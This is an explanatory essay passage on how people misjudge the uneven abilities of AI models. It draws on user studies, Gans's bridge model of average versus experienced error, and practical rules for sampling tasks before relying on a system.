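A more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. A user might correctly give the weaker model only arithmetic but assume the stronger one can handle all three subjects. If the three come up equally often, the weaker model gets every question it is given right, and the stronger one gets a third of its questions wrong. The stronger model still does more useful work,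 so whether the user is worse off depends on how much damage a wrong answer does.

To test this on real models, Vafa and colleagues used their program to estimate what people would expect of eight models, then scored how well those expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, when right and wrong answers counted equally. But when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, it had the worst, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

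That reversal is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. With such a heavy penalty, the score nearly equals the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61 percent, a one-point difference estimated from 500 pairs of questions. There is stronger evidence that people would have given each of the eight models better than even odds on the questions it got wrong.

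Participants who saw a correct answer to a question about household spending and saving became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2-70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly identified one soccer player's position after a series of swaps, but failed an almost identical question about another player.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found the same tendency in another experiment. People expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, and they kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

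Professionals can make this mistake in their own field. In the experiment that introduced the term "jagged frontier", Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, it substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks, which were inside the frontier, and worsened it on others that seemed similar but were outside. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the losses to consultants misjudging which tasks GPT-4 could do. This explanation fits the other evidence, but a consultant with no general view of GPT-4's abilities might also have accepted a wrong answer just because it was well written.

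### Newer experiments on errors and trust

Dreyfuss and Raux tested a version of ChatGPT from August 2023, and the other models in these studies are also old, so the models' scores don't describe current systems. The findings about people may last longer, but people have had several more years to get used to chatbots.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. In the experiment, 577 people each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions, with one, three or five errors among them. The errors were all on the simplest diagrams for some people and all on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each one it drew correctly.

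More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. People who had seen easy errors bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen hard errors bid 25, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true difference could still be about 3 cents, which is roughly how much two extra errors lowered bids. So any effect of difficulty on bids was probably small, but the experiment doesn't rule one out.

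This result might also differ from the earlier ones for other reasons. The hardest diagrams in the demonstration had only seven boxes, so they were much easier than the hard problems in the mathematics experiments. Participants also saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool's strange weaknesses if they can tell where those weaknesses are.

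Easy errors reduced people's general expectations of AI slightly more than hard errors did, but they didn't clearly change the bids. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. If this result holds up, human projection may be strongest among people who know the least about AI.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how people's impressions of an AI carry over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with its accuracy set separately for each task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people adjusted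 their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule.

Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each new task. That seems too strict, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. A user who doesn't know how good a system is can reasonably carry over some of what they have learned from earlier tasks. Users' slowness to adjust is harder to defend. Someone whose first session with a chatbot went badly may keep underestimating it long after the evidence has changed.

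### Which answers people see

People don't see a random sample of a chatbot's answers on social media. They might share a chatbot's advice to walk to the car wash because it is funny, but they have little reason to share advice to drive there. Striking mistakes therefore probably spread more widely than routine successes, though this is an assumption rather than a measured result.

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot receives 100 million easy questions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or 10,000 in total. If its developers cut its error rate to a tenth, it will still make 1,000 mistakes a day, enough to fill anyone's social media feed. A person who judges the chatbot by the mistakes in their feed might see no improvement.

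Company announcements have the opposite bias, which Tao complained about in the case of the mathematics results. Someone who follows only those announcements will see a series of difficult successes and hardly any failures, which is the kind of evidence that led people to expect too much in the experiments.

People may also be judging different systems under the same name. Karpathy, quoted in The Decoder, described two groups who talk past each other. One group tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and judged it by its silly mistakes. The other used the newest models, which then included GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, with professional tools for programming, mathematics and research. Karpathy thinks the first group's impression is out of date.

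He didn't measure how many people belong to each group, and the second group's view is also incomplete. Programmers use the models for the type of work where the models have improved most, so they may overestimate how well the models do other work. A difference in settings alone can create the same disagreement, as Grok 4.1's car-wash answers with and without reasoning showed. A screenshot of a wrong answer may not show which version produced it.

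### What an average score hides

A benchmark score avoids these selection problems because it counts every answer. But the average can still mislead users about the risk they face, as the economist Joshua Gans explains in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons. The bridge is firm near each pylon and sags in between, so long gaps are more dangerous than short ones. Suppose half the gaps are 2 meters long and half are 8 meters. The average gap is 5 meters. But the long gaps make up 80 percent of the bridge's length, so the average gap a person experiences while walking across is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If they consider gaps over 6 meters unsafe, the 5-meter average would wrongly reassure them.

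In the full version, tasks lie along a line, and the model has the correct answers at randomly scattered points. It estimates the answers in between, with an average squared error of *X*/6 within a gap of length *X*. With λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. But a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap it falls in has an average length of 2/λ. The expected squared error for a user is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) for a gap of average length.

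Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 meters. The average gap the walker experiences falls to 3.4 meters, which is safe by the walker's standard, but 80 percent of the distance is still in the longer gaps. In the same way, a better model can make fewer or smaller errors overall and remain just as uneven.

Users gain a lot from knowing where an AI is unreliable. In Gans's model, a perfect answer is worth 1, doing without the AI is worth 0, and larger errors reduce the value of an answer, eventually below zero. If an AI's answers are worth exactly 0 on average, a user who has to rely on it for every task gains nothing. A user who could see how reliable the same AI was on each task, and used it only where that helped, would gain about 0.34 per task on average.

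This is a theory, not a measurement of any chatbot. Gans assumed stored answers with estimates in between to keep the mathematics simple, so the theory's resemblance to the retrieval claim isn't evidence that language models work that way. The doubling of the error also depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask common questions, and the model has many stored answers near those questions, they will have a better experience than the theory predicts.

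Projecting human abilities onto a model makes the problem worse, because it can mislead users about where the model fails. They will rely on the model for tasks that people find easy and avoid it for tasks that people find hard, even if its failures are unrelated to how hard people find a task.

### How to sample tasks before judging

Testing a system on a small, planned sample of tasks can correct much of this misjudgment. The following rules are for someone deciding whether to use a system, but most also apply to someone who wants to make a public claim about it.

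1. **Choose the tasks before seeing any results.** Take them from real work, such as last month's emails, because the examples that come to mind first are usually the odd ones. Someone who wants to know whether a system generalizes should instead write new problems that are increasingly unlike published ones.
2. **Include tasks that people find easy as well as tasks they find hard.** A test of only hard tasks would miss the kind of gap that the 15-puzzle model had, and a test of only trick questions would miss nearly everything the system can do.
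3. **Predict each result before running the task.** If the predictions follow human difficulty and the results don't, human difficulty is a poor guide to this system.
4. **Fix the number of tasks in advance and count them all.** Even 30 successes in a row leave room for a failure rate of up to about 10 percent, by the 95 percent bound used earlier. That may be acceptable for first drafts but not for medical doses.
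5. **Score each kind of task separately.** Suppose a system makes mistakes in 1 of 20 emails and 6 of 20 contracts. If four-fifths of the work is email, the overall error rate is about 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent. The average hides the obvious decision, which is to use the system for emails and keep it away from contracts, or have someone check every contract.
6. **Weigh mistakes by what they cost, not by how strange they look.** A ridiculous answer that anyone would notice may do less harm than a plausible one that nobody checks.
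7. **Record the model, its settings, its tools and the date.** Repeat the sample with fresh tasks when any of these change, since a result for the free version in March may say little about the paid version in October.
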